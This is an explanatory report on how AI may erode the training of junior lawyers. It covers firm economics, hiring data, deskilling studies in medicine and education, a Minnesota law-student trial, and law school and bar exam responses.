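Ng (2026), in *AI is Removing the Work that Taught Lawyers how to Become Lawyers*, gives a partner's account of what juniors learned from their work. Research taught them to tell a useful case from one that only looked relevant, and drafting made them decide how to structure an argument. Heavy comments on their drafts showed them how someone who had dealt with the problem many times saw it.

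Reading documents also gives a junior a sense of what is normal. An associate who has read 200 leases knows how a clause on change of ownership is usually worded, so they notice an odd one. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully write it down. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, treats working alongside an expert as the way to acquire it.

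Some of the hours junior lawyers spent on document review probably taught them very little. Reading 300 leases at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. If an associate learns most of what there is to learn from the first 30 leases, which take ten hours, the other 90 hours mainly bring in fees, $45,000 at $500 an hour. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly lawyers learn from document review, so the figure of 30 is a guess.

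Long repetition helps juniors by exposing them to rare cases. If one lease in a hundred contains a dangerous clause, an associate who reads 30 leases has a 26% chance of seeing one, compared with 95% for an associate who reads 300. But a partner who picks the 30 leases can include one with the clause. The partner can also explain what the associate missed, which client deadlines often leave no time for.

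### Why might each firm train too few juniors?

The economist Gary Becker observed that firms have little reason to pay for skills that an employee can take to a rival. Law firms got round this by charging clients for the work juniors did while learning. *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent blog post by the economist Luis Garicano, puts the price of a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

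Suppose a junior costs a firm 100 to employ and train and produces work worth 80. Once trained, the junior will yield a surplus of 75 to whichever firm then employs them, and the chance that this is the same firm is 0.4. The firm's expected gain is:

80 − 100 + (0.4 × 75) = 10

The firm hires. If AI then does part of the work, so that the junior's own output is worth only 50, the sum becomes:

50 − 100 + (0.4 × 75) = −20

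The firm doesn't hire. For the profession as a whole, though, it makes no difference which firm ends up with the trained lawyer, so the whole surplus counts:

50 − 100 + 75 = 25

The firm ignores the 45 (0.6 × 75) it expects to go to its rivals. Economists call such a benefit an externality. A firm can also recruit lawyers its rivals have trained, but it can do so whether or not it trains anyone itself.

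A retention rate of 0.4 is plausible. The *Law School Hiring Report* (2026) from SurePoint, which sells data and software to law firms, followed graduates who joined the 200 highest-earning American firms between 2015 and 2022. About half were still at the same firm three years later (49% of those from the 14 top-ranked law schools and 54% of the rest). Some of the surplus arrives after the third year, when more of them will have left. Even at 0.5, the firm in the example would lose 12.5.

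The example assumes that experienced lawyers keep their value. If AI cut the later surplus below 50, training the junior would be a loss for the profession too, and the firm would be right not to hire them.

It also leaves open why the junior doesn't pay for the training. A junior who accepted a salary 20 lower would let the firm break even, and could expect to earn more later. Ide answers that beginners have no savings and can't borrow against expertise, because a lender can't repossess it. They can offer only their labour, which AI makes less valuable. In the model, this problem appears when wages have fallen to zero. Some American firms start associates at $235,000, so they have plenty of room to pay less. But firms compete for graduates on salary, and the first to cut pay would lose its best applicants.

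### Garicano and Rayo's theory of apprenticeship

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model an apprentice who does menial work in exchange for knowledge. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) uses a law firm to explain two ways AI affects this exchange. AI raises the amount a junior must know to be useful to the firm, and it raises the amount a trained lawyer can do and bill. Whether training is still worthwhile depends on which rises faster.

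Garicano and Rayo divide the output of a fully trained person by that of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the result is above e (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the argument shows where e comes from. Suppose the junior works unpaid during training and can leave at any time with the skills learned so far. The firm therefore teaches gradually, so that staying is always at least as attractive as leaving. If both sides discount the future at a rate r, and a trained lawyer produces M a year, then training that lasts T years is worth this much to the firm:

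T × M × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T is 1/r, and the junior starts work at M/e, about 37% of a trained lawyer's output. AI that produces less than that on its own changes nothing, because the firm would have taught the junior that much at the outset anyway. Once AI produces more, the junior has to start at a higher level, and the firm has less left to teach in exchange for work. The table assumes M is 300 and r is 20%.

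| AI's output alone | Trained lawyer ÷ AI | Junior's starting output | Years of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 110 | 5.0 | 552 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 150 | 3.5 | 520 |
| 250 | 1.2 | 250 | 0.9 | 228 |

When the ratio falls to 2, training loses only 6% of its value to the firm, but at 1.2 it loses 59%. Recruiting and supervising juniors also costs money, so a firm would stop hiring them well before the value reached zero. If AI raised the trained lawyer's output to 750 while AI's own output rose to 250, the ratio would be back at 3 and training would be worth 2.5 times as much as in the top row.

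Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for lawyers. It would be hard to do because a firm would have to put a value on what AI produces alone, and AI's drafts meet most marking criteria but are rarely free of mistakes. The theory also describes only one apprentice and one master, so it leaves out rivals who might hire the apprentice away.

Ide argues that training could get worse even if the number of junior jobs stayed the same. If the best lawyers need fewer juniors, some beginners will learn from weaker mentors and become weaker mentors themselves. Suppose a leading partner runs two deals at a time with four juniors on each, and AI cuts the number needed to two per deal. The partner would then have to run four deals at a time to train as many people as before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI is more consistent with fewer places under the best mentors than with more, but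 acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce.

### Are firms choosing experienced lawyers over beginners?

According to SurePoint's figures, hiring of new graduates has been flat at the 200 highest-earning American law firms, while their hiring of associates from other firms (lateral hiring) has risen since 2023.

| Year | New graduates | Lateral associates | Laterals as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
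| 2021 | 9,247 | 10,400 | 53% |
| 2022 | 7,489 | 8,941 | 54% |
| 2023 | 7,640 | 6,476 | 46% |
| 2024 | 7,417 | 7,000 | 49% |
| 2025 | 7,426 | 7,852 | 51% |

Lateral hiring rose by 12% in 2025, but both it and the share of laterals were still below their 2022 levels. Firms may be returning to their earlier habits after a slow 2023. Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) points out that graduate recruitment levelled off before firms used AI widely. It suggests other causes, such as clients who won't pay for very inexperienced lawyers and the higher rates firms can charge for laterals.

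A separate survey, NALP's *Lateral Hiring Across U.S. Law Firms Sees Robust Growth in 2025* (2026), also found that lateral hiring rose, by 16.4% overall and 17.1% for associates, at 305 offices and firms. NALP's director, Nikia Gray, links the growth to a move towards more senior staffing. SurePoint's flat graduate figures are harder to reconcile with NALP's 7.5% fall at firms with more than 500 lawyers. The figures may differ because the 200 highest-earning firms include some smaller ones.

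Firms say they plan to shift toward more experienced lawyers. In a 2025 survey by Citi and Hildebrandt Consulting, 86% of large firms planned to employ more associates by 2027, but only 35% planned larger first-year classes, according to Law360 Pulse's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says*. Many of the others may plan to keep their classes the same size rather than cut them. Rusanow of Citi expects AI to remove tens of thousands of hours of first- and second-year work, while Brad Hildebrandt, who co-wrote the report, does not expect firms to lay off associates because of AI (Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025)). If both are right, firms would reduce junior jobs by hiring fewer new lawyers.

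Summer programmes have shrunk as well. In 2025 the average office took eight students for the summer before their final year, down from nine in 2024 and ten in 2023, according to NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026). Summer classes at the largest firms were the smallest since 2012, according to LSAC, the council that runs the American law school admission test.

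The decline may not continue. Firms made 0.4% more offers for summer 2026 than for summer 2025, and students accepted 52% of them, up from 49%. These figures imply about 6% more summer associates.

Few firms give AI as the reason for hiring fewer new lawyers, but the Australian firm MinterEllison has, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). Some firms are hiring technologists instead. In September the American firm Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology posts, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026), but that is too few to replace many associates.

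These figures fit the worked example but don't confirm it. Firms likely prefer laterals because another firm has already trained them and their work can be billed at once. Loyalty doesn't seem to be the reason, since 52% of lateral associates stay for three years, about the same as new graduates. Only a limited number of firms can rely on lateral hiring, because it adds nobody to the profession. The intake of about 7,400 a year is still large enough to maintain the supply of experienced lawyers, but if it shrank, firms would notice the shortage only several years later.

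### Do professionals lose skills when they use AI?

Deskilling can mean losing a skill or never acquiring it. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The study, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the patients in the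 two periods were otherwise alike, the doctors were missing about a fifth of those they would previously have identified.

The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, and the patient groups were not quite alike. One known difference makes the result look stronger, because the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the doctors should have found more. Zhou worries mainly about other differences between the groups and the lack of data on how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

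A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
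|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, where a loss might be easiest to miss.

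The inexperienced doctors are the closer comparison for junior lawyers. AI improved their results while they used it, but most of the gain disappeared afterwards, so it is unclear whether using the tool taught them to see better. They were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some harm from AI. Some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

#### How far does this apply to law?

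Sánchez's review of medical trials, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found that AI helped doctors with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. In the one randomised trial of diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The evidence on skill loss covers only detection, such as looking for growths on a screen. Detection is much more like looking for dangerous clauses in leases than advising a client, so it supports worries about document review more than worries about strategy.

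Even if a law firm never switches its AI off, its lawyers need unaided skill to check what the AI produces. Sánchez also describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when AI gave them a wrong suggestion, and training in AI did not prevent this. Hospitals can at least count the adenomas their doctors find, but most law firms have no record of how many clauses their lawyers miss, so their lawyers could lose skill without anyone noticing.

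The evidence on learning is more worrying for juniors than the evidence on experienced doctors. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked AI for help did worse after losing access to it. People who struggle with puzzles may ask for more help, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. The paper's statistical model suggests that how much people still reasoned independently while they had AI mattered more than how often they asked for help.

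### Who could pay for training?

The firm in the worked example loses 20 by hiring a junior. Any one of these changes would let it break even:

| What changes | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Junior's cost to the firm | From 100 to 80 |
| Chance that the junior stays | From 0.4 to 0.67 |
| Later surplus from a trained lawyer | From 75 to 125 |
| Grant for each junior hired | 20 |
| Payment from a firm that hires the junior away | 33 |

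Lower pay puts the cost of training on juniors. Kellogg Insight discusses a version in which they repay the firm by working for less for some years afterwards. That would suit people with family money better than people with debts.

Longer supervised practice before lawyers fully qualify could make juniors more likely to stay. But it would also keep them on trainee pay for longer and create no new work for them to learn from. Silicon Continent argues instead for a shorter route to being able to supervise AI. There seems to be no direct evidence about either approach in law.

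Taxes or a levy on all firms could fund a grant. Silicon Continent cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when employers provide certified training. A 20% grant is enough in the example, but firms would also receive it for juniors they would have hired anyway. If nine of ten juniors would have got jobs regardless, the fund would pay out 200 to create one extra place worth 25 to the profession. With a levy, most of that money would move between firms rather than be lost, but firms that never take on beginners would object to paying.

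A payment from the new employer is better targeted, because the firm that benefits from the training pays for it. In the example, a rival that pays 33 still keeps 42 of the surplus. But American conduct rules restrict agreements that limit a lawyer's freedom to move, and a fee like this might make firms reluctant to recruit. Competing firms could instead share the cost of a joint training programme, as Silicon Continent also suggests, but each would still have to pay its own juniors' salaries.

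### Which kinds of practice work?

Ropes & Gray, a large American firm, lets first-year associates count about 400 hours of AI training and experimentation towards a yearly target of 1,900 billable hours. At the imaginary firm's salary cost of $167 an hour, 400 hours cost about $67,000 per associate. If the associate could have billed those hours at $500, the firm also gives up $200,000 in fees. The scheme therefore costs least where AI has already left juniors short of work. It lets associates learn without falling behind on their target, but learning to use an AI tool well doesn't necessarily teach them to recognise when its answer is wrong.

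Simulated matters teach legal judgement more directly. A partner could take 30 leases from a finished deal, include a few rare clauses, and compare the associate's report with what the firm now knows about them. Ten hours of the associate's time and two hours of feedback from a partner who bills $900 an hour would cost about $3,500. Reading all 300 leases in the deal would cost the firm $16,700 in salary, but the client used to pay for that. The main weakness is that nothing is at stake, since a junior who misses a clause doesn't have to explain it to a client. An exercise also can't easily reproduce a seller who avoids the question.

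Juniors can also try a task before they see AI's answer. The logic-puzzle study recommends tools that encourage a first attempt, delay help or give only hints. The extra time depends on how complete the attempt is. If a document takes seven hours by hand and 2.5 with AI, writing one a week by hand adds 216 hours over 48 weeks, about a ninth of a 1,900-hour year. Spending 15 minutes noting the likely answer before opening the AI draft adds far less time, but nobody seems to have tested whether it teaches lawyers as much.

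Tools designed to protect learning have so far been better at preventing harm than at improving skills. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that made learners aware of how much they were relying on AI. On a later test without AI, these learners scored close to people who had never used it. Earlier research found that assistants that hold back the answer could also prevent harm to learning, but it did not find that their users outperformed learners without AI.

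A firm can find out whether its training works by testing associates without AI. It could have them review twenty leases with known problems, which takes under seven hours, and repeat the test every six months to see whether each class is improving. It could also ask them to find errors planted in an AI report, since the firm will increasingly pay them for that skill.

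## How can law schools and licensing exams prepare students?

Lawyers need skills of their own to check AI's work, so law schools have to decide when students should start using AI and what they should first learn without it. The most direct evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, a randomised trial published in April 2026 by four University of Minnesota professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz.

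### The Minnesota trial

The professors expected that students who used AI to understand legal sources would reason worse about them later, when they had to work alone. About 100 students in the second or third year of the three-year American law degree took part. Each played an associate at a law firm and did four linked tasks about restrictions on personal property that bind later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's blog post, quotes the instructions and time limits.

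| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: write a short memo that combines five sources into one rule | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Comprehension: answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Application: write a memo applying the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revision: improve the application memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

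The professors told the AI group to upload the sources, ask Gemini for the rule, check its answer against the sources and ask follow-up questions. Schwarcz says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that they wanted to imitate careful use of commercial research tools.

The AI group's memos on the synthesis task were 50% to 70% better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School. The AI group also finished sooner, averaging about 61 minutes compared with the control group's 69, according to figures in a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026).

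The AI group showed no loss of comprehension and wrote better application memos than the control group, although neither group had AI for that task. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), the results contradicted the hypothesis the professors had registered before the trial. They had also designed the trial to detect harm, which makes the results more convincing.

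On the revision task, students with weaker memos improved them, while those with stronger memos tended to make theirs worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their wording less precise. He is less sure of this explanation than of his account of the application task, because the trial collected little evidence about how students revised.

### Did AI improve the students' understanding?

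Schwarcz thinks AI helped students understand the rule, which then helped them apply it. When the professors controlled for each student's performance on the synthesis task, the AI group's advantage on the application task disappeared.

Better notes could also explain this pattern. Students could consult their own synthesis memo while writing the application memo, so the AI group worked from a document that AI had improved. The comprehension questions, which students answered without notes, showed no loss from using AI, but the published summaries report no clear gain either. Giving both groups the same notes for the application task would help separate the two explanations. The difference matters a great deal to a law school that wants to know whether students have learned anything, but hardly at all to a law firm, because an associate normally keeps the first memo.

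A commenter on Leiter Reports objected that the control group had too little time to read and write. Schwarcz replied that the sources were 12 pages long, that he and his colleagues had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the control group used an average of 69.46 of the 75 minutes. But an average that close to the limit could mean that many students ran out of time. He concedes that some would have done better with more time, and he doesn't know how they divided their time between reading and writing.

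The revision result could also be explained by regression to the mean. Any mark includes some luck, so students who scored highest on one memo will tend to score a little lower on the next, and the weakest will tend to rise. Everyone in the trial revised with AI, so there was no group revising by hand to show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

Other trials have found different effects on strong students. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave GPT-4 to students taking law exams and found that it improved their multiple-choice answers but not their answers to complex essay questions. It helped the weakest students most and could hurt the strongest. Schwarcz says strong students also gained in the later trial of o1-preview and Vincent AI. Using AI to revise a memo that a student has already thought through may be riskier than using it to start one,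 even with a capable model.

#### What three hours can't show

The trial tested whether students could use one rule within the same afternoon. Lawyers also need to work out unfamiliar rules years later, and Schwarcz regards that skill as the main thing he teaches. Students who let AI do the first reading of every case for three years might never acquire it, even if they understood each case well. The participants had also finished their first year, so they had already learned to read cases the traditional way.

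Schwarcz considers this long-term risk the most serious one. He told the American Arbitration Association that "many law firms don't care about the long-term development of their lawyers" and that he has no data on it. A three-year trial would be difficult to run because a school would have to keep one group of students away from AI the whole time.

### Why have other studies found harm?

The best-known evidence that AI can harm learning comes from a study of about 1,000 high school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), those with unrestricted access did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. A second version of the tool, which gave teacher-designed hints, largely avoided this harm.

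*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months. Those who adopted AI got higher homework marks but lower marks on closed-book exams.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those who'd had access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays unaided.

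How students used AI seems to explain part of the difference between these studies. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, most users asked the chatbot to explain things. Those who had it write for them submitted far better essays in the first session, but their advantage disappeared a week later. This is suggestive at most, because that group was only 9% of AI users, about seven people, and students chose how to use the tool. Experiments that assign people to different ways of using AI are better evidence. In four of the six that Contractor and Reyes identified, steering learners away from having AI do the work raised their later test scores. In another experiment, written guidance stopped some students from pasting questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam marks.

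Another difference is that Contractor and Reyes measured what students learned in a fixed time, but homework has no fixed time. Suppose a student normally spends ten hours on an assignment and learns 20% more per hour with AI. If the student still spends ten hours, they learn 20% more in total, but if AI lets them finish in seven hours, they learn 16% less than they would have without it. They need to spend about 8.3 hours to learn as much as before. In the Chinese study, the loss was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students did about as well on exams.

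The students in the Minnesota trial had little chance to avoid the work, because they had a fixed task, money at stake and instructions to read the sources. A student doing ordinary assigned reading has none of these. The trial is therefore good evidence that careful use of AI need not harm learning, but weak evidence about what happens when a school simply allows AI.

The benefit of using AI may also depend on experience. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor registered a trial of an AI tool for drafting patent claims with lawyers at different levels of expertise. Contractor and Reyes report that using the tool improved later unaided work by senior patent lawyers but not by junior ones. This is less encouraging for law schools than the Minnesota result, and it comes from practising lawyers doing their own kind of work.

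### What are law schools doing?

Schools differ most over the first year. Schwarcz bans AI in his first-year classes and gives closed-book exams without access to it. He would train students to use AI in their second and third years, once they can ask whether a term is ambiguous or what the other side would argue. In 2025, by contrast, Case Western Reserve University in Ohio began requiring its first-year law students to earn a certificate in legal AI. The two policies are compatible if the certificate teaches students how AI fails while their other courses still make them read cases unaided.

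An American Bar Association survey in early 2024 found that 55% of the law schools that answered offered classes on AI, but only 29 schools answered. The share offering them has probably grown since. The figure also doesn't show how many students take the classes or what they learn.

Even a little training can change how students use AI. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. Some had no AI, some could use it, and some could use it after about ten minutes of training. Trained students were more likely to use AI than those who had access but no training (41% versus 26%), and their grades were 0.27 points higher, about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve grades.

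The size of the gain is somewhat suspect. If it came only from the extra 15% of students who used AI, each of them would have gained 1.8 grade points (0.27 ÷ 0.15), or about two letter grades. More likely, the training also helped students who would have used AI anyway, or the true effect is smaller. The experiment measured work that students did with AI, so it doesn't show whether training made them better at spotting issues without it.

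#### Teaching students to check

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India. Of these, 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, but 71.1% had no formal training in using AI ethically. Students who had repeatedly seen invented citations scored 4.2 out of 5 for how often they checked AI's sources, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one.

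John and colleagues suggest that students learn to check AI output after finding invented material in it, but it is equally possible that students who check more find more of it. The students volunteered for the survey, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students in general. If experience does teach checking, a school could provide that experience cheaply by handing out research memos that contain false citations.

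Students also need to know where chatbots are likely to make mistakes. John and colleagues tested three consumer chatbots on 60 contract law problems in early 2026. On two groups of basic questions, accuracy was between 80% and 100%. On ten problems about remedies that an Indian statute had changed in 2018, the three scored 70%, 60% and 50%, often confidently giving the old rule. A student who checks only whether a cited case exists will miss this kind of mistake, because the case is real but the law has changed.

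#### Feedback from AI

Law students have often had to wait for a single final exam to find out how they are doing in a course. According to *SoK* (2026), the American Bar Association, which accredits American law schools, now requires every course in the first third of the degree to include a formative assessment, meaning practice work with feedback. A professor who spends 20 minutes on each of 70 students' answers needs more than 23 hours to give feedback on one exercise.

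AI could do much of this, and professors seem to rate its answers highly. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, 2026), 16 American professors wrote 40 questions of the kind contracts students ask, answered them, and compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in about 75% of its comparisons with a professor's. They marked 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to teaching, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers (Stanford University, 2026).

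No student took part in that comparison, and a good answer doesn't necessarily teach well. A complete answer may teach less than a question that makes the student think. *SoK* finds evidence that individual feedback from people improves law students' grades, but no evidence that AI feedback does. It also warns that AI often marks too generously, which could leave a student confident but unprepared.

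The strongest evidence that teachers can use AI to improve learning comes from outside law. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as tutors that ask questions, practice exams, and simulated people for students to interview. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

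Most of these classes were in applied science, statistics and business analysis, where exam questions tend to have right answers. The trial also couldn't show which tools worked, and students reported no greater satisfaction with their courses. Like most of the instructors, a law professor could still make students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before AI gives an answer.

### What do the licensing exams test?

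Schools tend to teach what licensing exams test, so the exams can protect skills that students might otherwise leave to AI. GPT-4 passed the older American bar exam in 2023, but a person who passes such an exam under supervision and without AI still shows the knowledge needed to question AI output.

The NextGen bar exam, a new test from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, was first used in July 2026, in states including Maryland, Missouri, Oregon and Washington. It lasts nine hours instead of twelve, covers fewer subjects, and gives more weight to skills such as research, advising clients and negotiation. Candidates answer in writing on laptops in a supervised room. The emphasis on skills was not a response to generative AI, because the Conference approved the main design in early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

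England and Wales have used the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE) since 2021. Its first stage has 360 multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge. The second has 12 written and four oral practical tasks. In the oral tasks, candidates interview someone playing a client and argue before someone playing a judge. Candidates also need two years of qualifying work experience. The SQE was designed before ChatGPT, but its oral tasks are among the hardest parts of any licensing exam to delegate to AI.

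Neither exam asks candidates to supervise an AI tool. To test this without giving candidates access to AI, an examiner could hand out a memo with planted errors and the sources needed to find them. If the memo made 20 claims and four were wrong, a candidate who marked every claim as doubtful would find all four, so the marking has to penalise false alarms. With one mark for each error found and a quarter of a mark off for each correct claim flagged, that candidate would score zero (4 − 16 × 0.25). The errors would need to be kinds that persist as models improve, such as a missed exception or an outdated statute, because newer models may stop making the mistakes examiners see now.

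### Which skills can schools teach?

Reform advocates often propose that students spend more time on the skills lawyers will need when AI does the drafting, but the evidence that schools can teach those skills is mixed.

| Skill | Evidence that teaching works | NextGen bar exam | SQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing a problem | Training improved issue-spotting with AI; little evidence about unaided skill | Written | Written and in the client interview |
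| Checking AI's output | Little evidence from law; training in AI did not stop doctors accepting wrong suggestions | Only indirectly, through research tasks | Only indirectly, through research tasks |
| Interviewing clients | One promising programme in New Hampshire | Written questions about advising clients | Live interview |
| Negotiating | No good evidence on AI-era training | Written questions | No live negotiation |
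| Supervising AI systems | Short training raises use, but no trial has tested supervision | No | No |

The best direct evidence on teaching legal skills is for client interviewing. Since 2005 the law school at the University of New Hampshire has run a programme in which students practise with actors who play clients, build up a portfolio of work and join the state bar without taking its usual exam. A 2015 evaluation by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, found that the programme's graduates did better in interviews with actors than lawyers who had joined the bar in the previous two years did. Students have to apply for the programme, so selection may explain some of the difference.

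Clinics, where students help real clients under a lawyer's supervision, teach several of these skills at once. Students have to find out what the client needs and then explain an unwelcome answer. Clinics are expensive because one teacher can supervise only a few students. American accreditation rules require just six credit hours of practical courses, about 7% of a typical degree. AI could provide extra practice by playing a client who leaves out an important fact. Eight classes in the trial by Li and colleagues used similar role-play, but nobody has measured whether it prepares law students to interview a frightened or angry person.

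Framing a problem may be the hardest skill to teach with current exercises, because most of them supply the question. The Minnesota students received an email that told them which rule to find and gave them five sources to find it in. One reader of the study pointed out on Leiter Reports that this task differs from advising a client in an emotionally difficult dispute, where the lawyer first has to decide what kind of problem it is.

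### Larger classes and the student's choice

Law schools are enrolling more students while large firms are hiring fewer graduates. The number of applicants to American law schools for 2025 entry rose by about 18%, and first-year classes, which will graduate in 2028, grew by roughly 8%. In *The Job Market for New Law Grads*, Leipold reports that Nikia Gray of NALP warned against continued growth in class sizes until longer-term trends in the job market become clearer.

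A class 10% larger than the class of 2025 would need about 3,300 more jobs to keep the same share of graduates employed. If employers hired the same number of people as before, that share would fall from about 90% to 82%. Smaller firms and public agencies often struggle to recruit, so they might provide some of the extra jobs.

Students can't do much about class sizes, but they can limit how much money they risk on a law degree. Suppose tuition is $60,000 a year and the student gives up a job that pays $65,000. Three years of law school then cost $375,000. The table shows how long the extra salary takes to repay that, ignoring tax, interest and later pay rises.

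| First salary as a lawyer | No scholarship | Full scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| $155,000 (median in private practice, class of 2025) | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
| $85,000 | 18.8 years | 9.8 years |

The price of the degree matters much more at the lower salary, so a cheaper school may be a better choice than a famous one for someone who wants to work in legal aid or a small firm. Location matters too, because 65.6% of employed graduates in the class of 2025 found work in the state where they studied.

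Someone who starts law school in 2027 will graduate in 2030, and nobody knows what an associate's job will involve by then. But large firms now recruit so early that many students learn during or soon after their first year whether they are likely to get one of the best-paid jobs. A student in the example who left at that point would have spent $125,000, a third of the cost of the full degree.
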